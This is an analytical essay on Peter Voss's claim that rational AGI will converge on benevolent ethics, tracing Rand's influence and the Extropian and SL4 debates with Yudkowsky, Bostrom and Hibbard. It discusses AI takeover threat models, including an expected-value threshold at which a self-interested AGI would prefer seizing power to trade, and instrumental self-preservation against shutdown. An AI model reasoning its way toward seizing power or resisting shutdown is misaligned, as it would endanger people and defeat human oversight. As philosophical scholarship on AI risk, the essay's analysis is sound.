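# Peter Voss's Claim That Rational AGI Will Converge on Benevolent Ethics

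## Who Peter Voss is and what he claimed

Peter Voss, an engineer and software entrepreneur, has long argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that reasons well will tend to act morally. An AGI is a machine that can learn and reason across subjects as people do. Voss thinks nobody needs to engineer benevolence into such a machine, because good conduct comes with good reasoning. We call this the convergence claim.

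Voss's claim matters because much AI safety research starts from the opposite assumption. Researchers look for ways to give an AI good goals and to keep those goals in place as it grows more capable. If Voss is right, much of that work is unnecessary, and the effort should go into making machines think clearly. If he is wrong, a developer who took his advice would end up with a very capable machine and no reason to expect it to treat people well. Voss is unusual mainly in defending the idea openly, since an unspoken version of it seems to be common. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett point out that people tend to assume a more intelligent system will also be safer and more moral.

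### From business software to AGI

Voss moved from Germany to South Africa at age 12, learned electronics on the job and went into business for himself in 1979. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile, *Peter Voss*, he took his software company public in 1987, when it had 400 employees. He sold his interest in 1992 or 1993 (accounts differ) and moved to the United States in 1995.

According to Faggella's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, Voss then took a ten-year break from business and tried to work out what intelligence is, reading ethics, psychology and politics along the way. Danaylov's *Peter Voss on AI* (2014) adds that he also studied cognitive science and the theory of knowledge. Voss was teaching himself, and he did not treat ethics and engineering as separate subjects, which bears directly on his claim.

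Around 1993, Voss came across the work of the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand. Her system, Objectivism, bases ethics on reason and takes the individual's own life as the standard of value. *The Objectivist-Extropian Synthesis*, from The Rational Argumentator, reproduces Rand's own four-part summary of it: objective reality, reason, self-interest and laissez-faire capitalism. In a 2005 interview with the Atlasphere, partly preserved in the comments under the blog post *superlative summary* (2007), Voss credited Rand with helping him clarify his values and inspiring crucial parts of his theory of intelligence.

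Voss is sympathetic to Rand's philosophy but did not adopt all of it. Rand held that human choices have no prior causes, and Voss saw that this would rule out a rational machine, since machines are deterministic. He told the Atlasphere that he had spent several months writing up a way around the problem. His tie to Objectivism has lasted, and the Atlas Society, an Objectivist organisation, has an author page for him titled *Peter Voss*.

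Voss founded his first AGI company, Adaptive AI Inc. (also known as a2i2), in December 2001, which probably explains why Danaylov dates it to 2001 and the Lifeboat Foundation to 2002. In 2008 he launched Smart Action to sell the technology to call centres, and he ran that company until 2013, when he started AGI Innovations to develop the next version. This work led to Aigo, a conversational assistant, in 2017. According to the Intel podcast InTechnology, he is now chief executive and chief scientist of Aigo.ai, which sells what he calls a chatbot with a brain to firms such as 1-800-Flowers while it works towards AGI. The podcast also credits him as one of three people who coined the term AGI. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) dates the term to 2002, while the Lifeboat Foundation dates it to 2001.

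When Voss wrote about the morals of AGI, he expected to build it soon. In December 2005 he predicted that it would arrive in three to six years. He was wrong, but that does not count against his moral argument.

### Intelligence as the use of concepts

The fullest statement of Voss's theory is *Essentials of general intelligence*, an essay from August 2002. Voss (2002) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, with greater intelligence coping with more complex and more novel situations. He defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. He admits that this generality has a drawback, since IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would not have become champion if it had also been designed to learn languages, direct air traffic and diagnose illness.

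Voss holds that high-level intelligence consists mainly of forming and using concepts. The system senses features of things around it, each a value along a dimension such as size or colour, and stores them as patterns. A concept covers a range of values along many dimensions, so the system has to match new things to it approximately. The edges of the concept also shift with the task and the setting. A surgeon and a pilot, for example, mean different distances by "near". Voss treats the ability to form such concepts unaided as a key test of intelligence, which systems fail if their programmers entered the concepts by hand. He cites Rand's book on the theory of knowledge here, but also work on neural networks, robotics, perception and fuzzy logic, so the essay draws on much more than Objectivism. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, helped write its section on other research.

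Voss still gives concepts the central role in human-like thinking. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) presents a concept-based approach as a more direct path to AGI than statistical and generative systems. This affects how much we can learn about the convergence claim from today's AI. The claim concerns a machine with sound conceptual reasoning, so Voss could say that a badly behaved language model is not the kind of system he meant. That reply is fair up to a point, but it becomes harder to defend as such models become more capable.

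The theory bears on ethics in another way. Voss (2006) remarks that people understand the rule that one should never hurt another person to apply when nobody is attacking them, and that they are intelligent enough to find the exception without being told. If that is right, some of what we call moral judgement is ordinary skill with concepts and context, and a machine with that skill would have that part of moral judgement.

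Under the 2002 definition, a system's goals may be built in, set from outside or generated by the system itself, and nothing in the definition favours kind goals over cruel ones. A system could also know when a rule against hurting people applies without caring whether anyone gets hurt. Voss therefore needs a further premise to get from intelligence to benevolence. He looks for it in what he calls rational ethics, meaning moral principles derived by reason from what makes a life go well.

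### The Extropians, SL4 and Friendly AI

Voss developed these views among the Extropians, a mostly Californian movement that wanted to overcome human limits through technology and already took superhuman machines seriously. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, traces the movement to a magazine that the philosopher Max More co-founded in 1988, followed by an e-mail discussion list in 1991. Most members were radical libertarians, and Goertzel describes More's outlook as a mix of Rand and Nietzsche. Voss could therefore argue from Rand with less introduction than he would have needed in a philosophy department.

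In *Controlling AI*, an early post to this list, Voss (1996) was more worried than in his later writing. Another member had suggested that advanced artificial life would displace humans and that this might be good. Voss answered that he would die trying to prevent it. He wanted major advances in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI outsmarted people, so that its makers could develop AI that "shares our purposes". He expected such a machine to have some preassigned goals and something like pleasure and pain to motivate it. He also proposed building AI first as an extension of human minds, before it became too autonomous.

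In 1996 Voss treated shared purposes as something designers had to achieve in time, which differs considerably from the claim that rational AGI will converge on benevolent ethics. A decade later he expected powerful AGI to arrive long before any significant enhancement of human intelligence, which ruled out the plan to extend human minds first. The outcome then depended more on how an AGI separate from human minds would behave.

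Eliezer Yudkowsky, a younger member of the same circle, had made designing a self-improving AI his main project. Discussions on an e-mail list of his led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many people close to the institute joined SL4, short for "shock level four", a mailing list for discussing superhuman intelligence without first arguing over whether it was possible. The dispute over Voss's claim took place on both lists.

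Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI deliberately designed to have, and to keep, goals that are good for people. The Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out the idea at near book length and served as background to a shorter set of recommendations, the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI. In *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, Yudkowsky presented the work as the first specific proposal for design features that would produce a benevolent machine. Voss wrote an essay on the Guidelines. Hibbard (2003) also commented on them, complaining in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the institute had ignored the part politics must play in making AI safe.

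A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Most people want money as a means, but a miser may want it as a final goal. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is the most direct denial of Voss's position, and *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* concludes that high intelligence doesn't justify presuming a machine is moral. In a post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) still thought that superhuman minds would be bound by whatever was objectively moral, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted it.

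Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right gives one some motivation to do it. Voss's claim needs something like this, since a machine might work out the correct ethics without being motivated to follow it. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence that happens too fast for people to correct mistakes. Voss expected a "firm" takeoff, over months rather than hours or decades, which would leave little chance to repair a machine that turned out not to be benevolent.

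### Three claims that are easily run together

Voss set out most of his case in a December 2005 talk in Florida, published the next year as *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence for Legal Rights and Obligations*. He says that an AGI will behave well, that it will make its users more moral, and that an AGI without a mind of its own is more frightening than one with. A person could accept one of these claims and reject another.

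The convergence claim is that an AGI will itself behave well. Voss states it more strongly in some passages than in others. In one, he writes that an AGI's mind "may well be benign, rational, and moral" and that there is little evidence of danger unless someone designs the machine to do harm. Elsewhere he expects virtue to come with rationality as a matter of course. The weaker claim could be true simply because decent people built the machine, even if its reasoning contributed nothing. Only the stronger claim suggests that deliberate work on the machine's goals is unnecessary, so it is the one worth testing.

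In his claim about users, Voss imagines a personal AGI, part assistant and part friend, that helps its owner think through the consequences of a decision. He thinks people often become more moral simply by doing that. This may be true, but it depends little on the AGI's own character, since a system with no concern for anyone could still accurately predict the consequences of a quarrel. Voss also asks whether AGIs might act as "moral amplifiers" that make good people better and bad people worse, in which case the benefit would depend on who the users were. He says he has not explored this question very far.

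Voss finds an AGI with no mind of its own much more frightening than one that thinks for itself, because a mere tool is only as moral as the person using it. A powerful tool in bad hands is plainly dangerous, whatever one's theory of ethics. But his comparison also assumes that an independent AGI would be moral, which is the point in dispute.

The convergence claim is therefore the one to examine. The other two lend it some support. If thinking more clearly improves people, that hints at the link between reason and conduct that Voss expects in machines, although people also have sympathy and a fear of disgrace, and a machine may have neither. The danger of obedient tools is a reason to want the claim to be true, which matters when choosing what to build but is not evidence for the claim. Voss's admirers and critics do not always separate these questions. For example, one topic of his second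 interview with Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, was whether higher intelligence can make "us" moral, which is a question about people.

### What survives of his writings on ethics

Four of Voss's essays seem from their titles to bear most directly on the claim: "True Morality – Rational Principles for Optimal Living", "Description versus Pre-scription – and other Ethical Confusions", "SIAI's Guidelines for building 'Friendly' AI" and "Improved Intelligence Yields Improved Morality". The last title could refer to either the claim about machines or the claim about users. The Lifeboat Foundation lists all four essays, but readable copies are now hard to find. "True Morality" was once on Voss's website, optimal.org, and the reference list of the 2006 article still gives the address but misprints the title as "True Mortality".

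"Essentials of general intelligence" and the 2006 article are still available in full, and the mailing-list archives preserve at least some of Voss's posts. The 2006 article is the main source for his moral argument, which it presents in compressed form. Voss says in it that he had spent quite a bit of time some years earlier on whether one could devise a moral system based on rationality, and that this work underlies his claims about machines.

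## Voss's argument from rational ethics to benevolent machines

In the texts that survive, Voss does not set out the convergence claim as a formal argument, so a reader has to assemble it. Most of the parts are in his December 2005 talk, which *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* printed beside papers by Rothblatt, Dedon and colleagues (2006). An important addition comes from The Troubadour Podcast's *Exploring the Future of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss*, an interview apparently from 2024. Its host, who admires Rand, kept asking how a machine could discover moral principles on its own. Arranged to make the strongest case, the steps are these:

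1. An AGI will understand the consequences of its own actions, and of ours, better than people do, because it will think them through better.
2. It will lack the survival instincts that evolution gave people, which often get in the way of moral behaviour.
3. It will have no agenda of its own, and no inherent tendency to evil, unless someone designs one into it.
4. The purpose of ethics is human flourishing, and given that purpose, reason can work out which principles serve it, as a science would.
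5. Honesty, integrity and many other virtues are by-products of rationality.
6. An AGI will be more rational than people are.
7. An AGI will therefore tend to behave morally.

The treatment of ethics as a science comes from the podcast and the rest from the talk. Voss was fairly careful in the talk, warning that he had no room to support his controversial statements and writing only that an AGI's mind "may well be" benign. He also expected an AGI to be extremely naive in some ways, since it would never go to kindergarten, play with friends or have a dog die. This naivety qualifies the claim about foresight, because predicting how an action will affect people requires knowing a lot about them.

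### Removing bad motives

Much human wrongdoing fits Voss's account, as when people lose their tempers and regret it. Voss thinks that everyone ultimately wants people to be happy and live good lives, and that short-term decisions, such as starting a war, defeat this aim. If bad conduct is mostly error and impulse, then a being that makes fewer errors and has no such impulses should behave better.

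In the podcast, Voss divides emotions into two groups. Surprise, certainty, confusion and boredom are "cognitive" emotions, and a thinking machine needs some version of them, for instance to know that it is confused. Jealousy, hatred, lust and love serve survival and reproduction, and he sees no reason to build them into an AGI, since they would undermine its thinking. The machine would still recognise these feelings in people and take them into account, as a good psychologist can respond to a patient's distress without sharing it.

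But Voss would also leave out love, which would remove a reason not to hurt people, even if leaving out hatred removes a motive for doing so. A con man can recognise distress without sharing it, just as a psychologist can, but their aims differ, and the argument so far leaves the machine's aims unspecified. Voss had discussed AGI motivation with Danaylov in 2014, and in the podcast he says that AGIs will not be motivated to flourish themselves. He expects people to set the ultimate goals and the machine to work out how to reach them.

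The host's strongest challenge was that people took thousands of years to reject slavery. Voss replied that some people had benefited from it and that humans find new conclusions uncomfortable. He thought an AGI would have neither problem, so it would probably have recognized much sooner that slavery was wrong. He added that an AGI would not be omniscient and would have to learn from experience, as he had with communism, which once sounded reasonable to him.

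This is a good argument that an AGI would hold sound moral opinions, since a reasoner who owns no plantation has no motive to believe that slavery is right. It is a weaker argument that the AGI would act on those opinions. Thomas Jefferson wrote that slavery was wrong and kept slaves all his life, so his moral reasoning was not what stopped him from freeing them. Voss might answer that Jefferson had an interest in the matter and an AGI would have none. That would explain why the AGI doesn't keep slaves, but not why it would take any trouble to free them.

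### Rand's route from life to honesty

Voss's remaining resource is rational ethics. His model for it is Rand, who gave her derivation in an essay of 1961, "The Objectivist Ethics".

Rand defines a value as something one acts to gain or keep. This presupposes that the thing is a value to someone and that they face an alternative, since nobody acts to get what they will have regardless. The most basic alternative is existence or non-existence, and Rand holds that only living things face it. A plant dies if it stops drawing up water, while a stone remains a stone without doing anything. She concludes that only living things can have values, and that an organism's own life is the standard for what is good or bad for it.

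A plant pursues its life automatically, but people have to use reason to find out what their lives require. Rand therefore makes rationality the chief virtue and treats other virtues as applications of it. Honesty is the refusal to fake reality. A liar has to protect a false picture of the world from everyone able to see through it, and so comes to depend on other people's ignorance. Other people also live by their own judgement, so the rational way to get something from them is to trade, offering something they want in return. Force cuts them off from the judgement that makes them worth dealing with.

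The Objective Standard's *Loving Life* (2010) states that moral actions are selfish actions, which an individual takes to promote his own life. This ethics therefore requires fairly little benevolence. Rand's rational person does not rob or defraud anyone, and may be generous, but has no duty to help. An AGI that followed her principles perfectly would trade honestly, but it would help people who had nothing to sell only if it also happened to be kind.

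Voss keeps much of Rand's ethics. His remark that honesty and integrity are by-products of rationality is close to her account of the virtues, and in the podcast he says that an AGI would arrive at "objectivist principles" without having read her. The title of his lost essay, "True Morality: Rational Principles for Optimal Living", also suggests a person working out how best to live. Besides disagreeing with Rand about free will, he starts from a different premise. Rand argues from the individual's own life, while Voss starts from human flourishing, which he said "is the given" when the host objected that somebody had to discover its importance.

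### Huemer's objections

The philosopher Michael Huemer, who shares much of Rand's politics, criticizes her derivation in his "Critique of 'The Objectivist Ethics'". One of his objections is that Rand starts by assuming that value is always value *for* someone. Many people think that some things, such as the end of a child's suffering, are good without qualification, and her argument gives them no reason to change their minds. Another is that living things do not act only to preserve their own lives. Natural selection favours traits that help pass on genes, and many animals exhaust themselves or die while breeding.

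Huemer also objects that Rand never establishes that each person should pursue only what is good for that person. She needs this premise to reach egoism, and anyone who isn't an egoist already will deny it. Finally, people need reason to live, but this doesn't show that they need to be rational all the time, since many people are irrational about a great deal and still live long lives.

Objectivists reply to the last of these points that by "life" Rand meant the life proper to a rational being over its whole span, not bare survival. On their view, a thief who lives to ninety has done so by relying on other people's thinking. This helps, but much of the argument then depends on what "proper" means. If a proper life already excludes theft, the conclusion that theft is bad for the thief needs little further argument.

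Their reply about animals is better. In a later essay, "Causality Versus Duty", Rand wrote that to live is a person's basic choice, and that ethics sets out what this choice requires of those who make it. Her case then no longer depends on what salmon do. Morality becomes conditional: if you want to live, you should be rational, honest and productive. The Objective Standard regards the problem of getting from "is" to "ought" as solved. On this reading, Rand solved it by making every "ought" depend on the choice to live, so her solution doesn't apply to anything that has not made that choice.

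The Atlas Society's *What Is Morality Good For* reviews a book by the Objectivist philosopher Tara Smith, who criticises the Kantian idea that morality follows from the standards of reason alone. According to the review, Smith holds that reason has no authority of its own, and that people need a reason to be rational just as they need a reason to be moral. Voss is closer to the Kantian view than to Smith's, since he expects moral virtue from a machine because it is rational, whether or not it has a life to protect.

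### A machine with no stake in its own life

Rand considered a case very similar to Voss's. In "The Objectivist Ethics" she asks the reader to imagine an "immortal, indestructible robot" that moves and acts but that nothing can change or damage. She concludes that it could have no values, interests or goals, because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

A real AGI could be destroyed, since someone could switch it off or smash the hardware. But for Rand, being breakable is not enough to have values. A teacup is breakable and has none. A thing must also act to preserve itself, with its own continued existence at stake. Voss says, as reassurance, that AGIs are very unlikely to desire life, liberty or the pursuit of happiness, because such desires are products of evolution. On Rand's premises, however, the derivation then cannot begin, because a machine that does not have life as its standard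 has no need of virtues to sustain one.

An AGI could still know everything in Rand's ethics about people. Her values are facts about what is good for a particular kind of creature, and one can know what is good for a creature without pursuing it. A gardener, for example, may know exactly what slugs need to flourish and use that knowledge to get rid of them.

Voss tries to avoid this problem by taking human flourishing as given. When the host asked how a machine with no love of freedom could have produced the Declaration of Independence, Voss said that freedom is necessary for flourishing, so the conclusion follows logically. That may be right, and a capable machine could certainly do useful work on what makes people's lives go well. It might even do it better than we do. But the machine didn't reach the aim of human flourishing by reasoning. Somebody gave it that aim, which the convergence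 claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

Voss allows in the talk that an AGI might instead have a stake in its own existence. He doubts that AGIs will genuinely want "life, power, and protection", but adds that if they do, they will be quite capable of looking after themselves. In that case Rand's derivation can begin, but its standard is the AGI's life rather than ours. People would matter to the machine to the extent that dealing with them honestly served it.

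An AGI without evolved instincts might still try to preserve itself. *Singularity Principles*, a set of slides on the risks of superhuman AI, lists the supposed absence of biological motives among naive solutions. The slides argue that a system with any goal will develop subgoals of preserving itself and acquiring resources. Voss's favourite example is a million copies of an AGI trained as a cancer researcher. Even without a fear of death, each copy could infer that it cannot research cancer if it is switched off. How far such a machine would go to stay on depends on the details of its goal, and a designer could try to make it accept being switched off.

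### When honest trade pays

If the AGI has interests of its own, Voss's argument depends on honest dealing with people being the best way to serve them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that trading with people is certain to be worth 10 to the AGI, while a successful seizure of power is worth 100 and a failed one is worth 0. An agent that cares only about its own expected gain then prefers trade only while its chance of seizing power successfully is below 10 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance, for example, an attempt has an expected value of 20, so the agent attempts it.

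More generally, if trade is worth T, success S and failure F, and S is greater than T, seizure is the better choice for the AGI once its chance of success exceeds (T − F)/(S − F). People can raise that threshold by making trade more valuable or failure worse. If trade were worth 50, the threshold would be 50 per cent. If trade stayed at 10 but failure were worth −100, it would be 55 per cent. A high threshold helps, but if the AGI keeps getting more capable, its chance of success may eventually exceed it. Better foresight doesn't help people either, because it lets the AGI estimate its chances more accurately and wait until they are good.

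Rand would reject the number 100. She held that the interests of rational people do not conflict, as long as nobody wants what they have not earned. People who live by force depend on their victims, who have less reason to produce and will fight back or leave. The lost production and lifelong danger make seizure worth less than trade, so T is greater than S in the example, and no chance of success makes seizure attractive.

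Human beings who exploit others often do harm their own interests. A ruler who plunders the farmers goes hungry the next year, and even a clever swindler usually has to keep moving. Yet slave owners lived off forced labour for generations, and Voss grants that some people benefited from slavery. An Objectivist would say that they were mistaken about their true interests. That may be so, but the answer again relies on a conception of the good life that already includes morality.

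The argument is weaker still for a being that needs nothing people make. In the podcast Voss describes machines that work around the clock, copy themselves a million times and do any desk job for the price of a $10,000 machine. He expects massive unemployment because people will offer better value in very few jobs. At first an AGI would need people to carry out its experiments, but later, he says, it would have robots do them. An AGI would therefore gain most from trading with people while it is new, and gain less as it succeeds. Its good behaviour early on would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

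An economist might answer that, by the principle of comparative advantage, trade can benefit both parties even when one is better at everything, since each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. An AGI could therefore gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it doesn't follow that it would gain more by trading than by taking their land and power stations.

Objectivists can also argue that a rational person acts on principle rather than recalculating the merits of fraud at every opportunity. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of a lie, so a policy of honesty is safer than a series of clever exceptions. This seems to me the most persuasive argument for egoists to behave decently. But it depends on the limits of human foresight, and Voss expects an AGI to have far better foresight than we do. A machine that is better at spotting safe exceptions has less reason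 to keep to the rule.

### The AGI that the military builds

One of Voss's own examples is awkward for the convergence claim. He says it would make a big difference whether his company or the military built the first AGI. An AGI whose whole purpose was to kill the enemy, he writes, would presumably have a different psychology from one designed to help people in their daily lives.

This belief is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the stronger form of his claim. Both machines could reason equally well. If reason alone led to benevolence, one would expect the military machine to reject its purpose, or at least to become more like the other machine as it improved. Voss doesn't predict that. He treats the designers' purpose as shaping the machine's mind, and he says twice in the talk that an AGI will be harmless or without an agenda unless somebody designs it otherwise.

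A defender could say that Voss is describing only the first applications and that reason would eventually make AGI benevolent. Nothing in the talk rules this out. But Voss expected a firm takeoff over a matter of months, and an AGI built to kill might kill many people in that time before it became benevolent.

The exception for deliberate design also leaves out mistakes. Voss considers machines that their makers meant to be helpful or lethal, but not a machine that was meant to be helpful and ended up pursuing something slightly different. His own plans would need to guard against this. He wants everyone to have a personal assistant that serves its owner's agenda and acts as "a little angel" on the owner's shoulder. When the owner wants to do something cruel, the assistant can't do both, so somebody has to decide in advance which role comes first.

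Voss routinely made such decisions in his commercial work. He told the podcast that his company's call-centre system was not meant to be creative, because clients want an agent that follows the business rules rather than inventing its own way of selling.

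## The dispute with Yudkowsky and others over Friendly AI

Yudkowsky came to think that an AGI's designers would have to take far more care over its goals than Voss took over his call-centre system, and that intelligence would not make up for a lack of that care. The record of their dispute is thin. Only one of Voss's mailing-list posts on the subject has been found, from August 1996, and no direct reply to him from Yudkowsky has been found, though the archives are large and may hold more.

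Some of the argument took place in person. Goertzel (2002), who was building an AGI system called Novamente, ended an essay on the morality of AGI by crediting the SL4 list and face-to-face discussions with Yudkowsky and Voss. He added that neither man fully agreed with him. *About Peter Voss*, a podcast page, also lists a recording of a colloquium on the law of transhuman persons under the names "Voss & Yudkowsky". Most of what we know about the dispute comes from what each man wrote to other people.

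### When Yudkowsky trusted superintelligence

In his 1996 post, Voss agreed that superhuman AI was coming and expected it to matter more than nanotechnology, since an AI could develop nanotechnology itself. But he valued AI only to the extent that it would expand his own life and the lives of people dear to him, which is close to Rand's standard of value. He also warned against leaving the design of AI to random or evolutionary processes.

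Yudkowsky was the less cautious of the two in those years. In December 1998 Bostrom told him that a superintelligence might recognise good and bad without being motivated to act on the difference, and suggested building in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky called this exactly the wrong answer. He argued that designers would have to define words such as "human", and that a bad definition might condemn people to live for trillions of years, forbidden to change themselves even to relieve their boredom. Mistakes in the starting values would either cancel out or grow, he thought, and nobody could predict which. He wanted to program the AI to look for correct answers rather than give it particular ones, and thought it would be immoral to ensure that the AI was kind to humans.

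Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out how people meant a moral system to apply. The designers therefore had to choose a system that valued human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. They could add safeguards, such as a clause letting people overrule its other laws by democratic decision. Bostrom admitted a mistake might be fatal. But he thought protecting people was a sensible precaution even on Yudkowsky's view, in case human life turned out to have great moral value.

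A month later, in *Re: Subjective Morality*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a philosophy he called Externalism. He wrote that questions of right and wrong have true and false answers, just as a question about the mass of a particle does. He thought that nobody yet knew the answers and that they were probably as strange as quantum physics, and he was building superintelligences to find them.

This view, like the convergence claim, relies on reason to lead a machine to the right ethics. But Voss thinks that ethics is about human flourishing, so he expects the result to be good for people. Yudkowsky did not expect this. *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (den Otter, 2000) quotes a message in which Yudkowsky imagined that he and den Otter were superhuman minds and that an objective third mind had decided they needed killing. He wrote that they would agree and commit suicide. Anyone who leaves ethics for a machine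 to discover runs some risk of this kind, unless they already know roughly what it will find.

### What changed between 2000 and 2002

Yudkowsky told den Otter that a self-centred point of view was a product of evolution, and that an AI would have no more reason to favour itself than to favour den Otter or a quark. He and Voss agreed on this. Den Otter objected that any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself, and that it would see other intelligent beings as weak points in its control. He thought selfishness would therefore emerge even if nobody had built it in.

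By September 2000 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that there was a correct morality for the machine to find. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, posted to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (2000) said that the default seemed to be that all ultimate goals are arbitrary. He still concluded, cheerfully, that a superintelligence should do what people ask, "for lack of anything better to do". This doesn't follow, because a machine with nothing better to do also has no reason to obey. Two days later he discussed a worse possibility, that the machine would see no particular difference between humans and other matter.

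*Creating Friendly AI*, which followed in 2001, treated benevolence as something to design, and analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from ours. As Goertzel describes the proposal, being good to humans would be the AI's top goal and everything else would serve it. The AI would keep itself alive, for example, because that would let it do more good. Its makers would teach it what friendliness meant, since the idea was too subtle to capture in rules, and would keep it off the internet until it understood. The AI might later rewrite itself, but it would judge each change by whether it made the AI more friendly.

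Yudkowsky later decided that even this had not gone far enough. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would have done. He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI by 2001, but he kept planning to build because he didn't really believe that failure was possible. He also disliked admitting that he wasn't ready to write code. After 2002, his rule was not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

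The essay explains a change in how much proof he wanted before building anything. It gives little direct argument against the convergence claim, apart from a remark that the target is small compared with the range of things one might build. His reasons are mainly in the messages of 2000.

### Yudkowsky's case against Voss's premises

Voss expects an AGI to behave better than people because it will lack the instincts that evolution gave them. Yudkowsky answers that evolution also gave people their kindness. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, had argued that a human-made AI would itself be a product of millions of years of evolution, and would soon grasp that it owed its existence to its creators. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had shaped the makers, and that nobody could assume that what they made would behave the same way. The AI might well understand that it owed its makers something,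 but it would not necessarily feel grateful, because gratitude in people depends on machinery that a designed mind need not have.

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint to the SL4 mailing list in May 2002. He wrote that metaphors for Friendly AI mislead engineers because they "expect behaviors that are not automatic". Voss's picture of a personal AGI as a little angel on its owner's shoulder is open to this complaint, since angels are good by definition, but someone has to program an assistant to be good. Voss's surviving answer is that virtue comes from rationality, so a machine doesn't need the feelings. If he is right, their absence matters little, so the point about evolution can't settle the dispute alone. Much depends on whether reason can supply a motive.

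Voss also says that an AGI will have no agenda of its own and no inherent tendency to evil. Jon Reeves made a similar point on the Extropians list when he asked why an AI would go to the trouble of exterminating several billion people. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no motive to, but said the danger was that it would use people "for spare parts". Voss's exception for machines designed to do harm doesn't cover this case, because an indifferent machine could do harm without being designed to, if its task used up things people depend on.

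Yudkowsky's most important point concerns how a mind comes to have a new goal. List members called a final goal a "supergoal" and anything wanted as a means to it a "subgoal", and Yudkowsky complained in September 2000 that nobody was distinguishing the two. When one member doubted that a superintelligence could exist without curiosity, Yudkowsky answered that it could seek knowledge only to grant human wishes better. He argued that it needn't enjoy discovering a new solar system, since goals and the ability to model reality are enough for a mind. When Eugene Leitl predicted that a self-improving AI would branch out into many kinds, Yudkowsky asked what supergoal would make that a good subgoal.

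An AGI that already wants people to flourish was benevolent before it started reasoning, and one that wants something else has no evident reason to adopt that goal for its own sake. This is an objection to Voss's claim that greater rationality leads to virtue, and taking human flourishing as given doesn't answer it.

The argument assumes that a mind's goals form a tidy hierarchy, but people's goals don't, and people sometimes change what they want most after noticing that two of their desires conflict. Voss's own definition of intelligence allows for a system that generates its goals itself. Such a system might revise its final goals on reflection, but that gives no reason to expect the new goals to be kind.

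A defender of Voss could instead build an AGI whose goal is to find out what is right and do it, much as Yudkowsky had wanted in 1998. Sebastian Hagen described a similar goal of his own on SL4 in 2004. He wanted whatever had objective moral relevance, didn't know what that was, and meant to apply more intelligence to finding out. If nothing had such relevance, he thought, then nothing he did would matter anyway. Wilson (2004) replied in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* that other reasoners would probably regard an agent who really meant this as a time bomb. Such a machine would at least have a motive to act on any moral truths it found. But its makers would have to build that motive in, and they couldn't predict what it would do if it found no moral truths.

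None of this establishes how likely a bad outcome is. The economist Bryan Caplan made this point on Econlib (2016) in reply to Yudkowsky's claim that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan wrote that no creature is automatically nice, and that Yudkowsky needed the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that premise plausible, but only because governments would build such machines on purpose. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter. His arguments from 2000 are therefore strong against the claim that good reasoning makes a machine good, but much weaker against the view that decent developers will probably build a good one.

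Nobody in this dispute used the phrase "orthogonality thesis", because Bostrom introduced it only in 2012, as *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* records. People on the lists expressed the idea in other words. In May 2003, Hibbard wrote that "values and intelligence are independent" to reassure readers who feared that an AI devoted to human happiness could never become more intelligent than humans. This independence counts against Voss's claim, but it also means that a benevolent AI can be as intelligent as any other.

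### The critiques of the SIAI Guidelines

Voss's essay on the Singularity Institute's Guidelines might have shown how he answered these arguments, but its text has not been found, and the title does not indicate what he objected to. He put "Friendly" in quotation marks, which may express doubt or may equally just mark an unfamiliar term.

Hibbard's critique of the same Guidelines does survive, and is easy to confuse with Voss's. Hibbard wanted to give an AI simple values that rewarded it for human happiness, which it would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. Its learning and reasoning needed only to be accurate. Voss could accept the part about reasoning, but Hibbard didn't expect accurate reasoning to produce the values. According to the page *SIAI critique*, when someone defended the Guidelines as a plan for minds that derive their own values, Hibbard answered that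 values can only be derived from values. So he and Voss could both criticise the institute's plan and still disagree about whether reasoning can produce values, which was also the point at issue between Voss and Yudkowsky.

### When to work on Friendliness

Hibbard's critique started a long argument on SL4, and one message in it is the best contemporary evidence that Voss took part in the wider dispute. Schoon (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, sided with Yudkowsky. He wanted an AI to understand why its values were good, so that it could reconstruct them if somebody tampered with them or its mind changed greatly. He warned that an AI that followed the letter of a rule about happiness might fill everyone with tiny machines that kept them blissful. He added that if nobody could find a way to make an AI competent to choose values, nobody should try to build a mind at all.

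Schoon then mentioned that Goertzel and Voss had opposing views, which the list already knew. In a footnote he suggested that the disagreement might be the familiar one over "when" to work on Friendliness, "not 'if'". He thought the answer depended on how cautious one wanted to be and how seriously one took the chance of a danger arising too quickly for people to correct.

This is second-hand evidence about Voss, and Schoon doesn't describe Voss's view. It also fits poorly with the convergence claim. If sound reasoning leads to benevolence, the work doesn't become necessary at a later stage. Voss may have held a milder view in 2003 than in 2005, or Schoon may have been thinking mainly of Goertzel.

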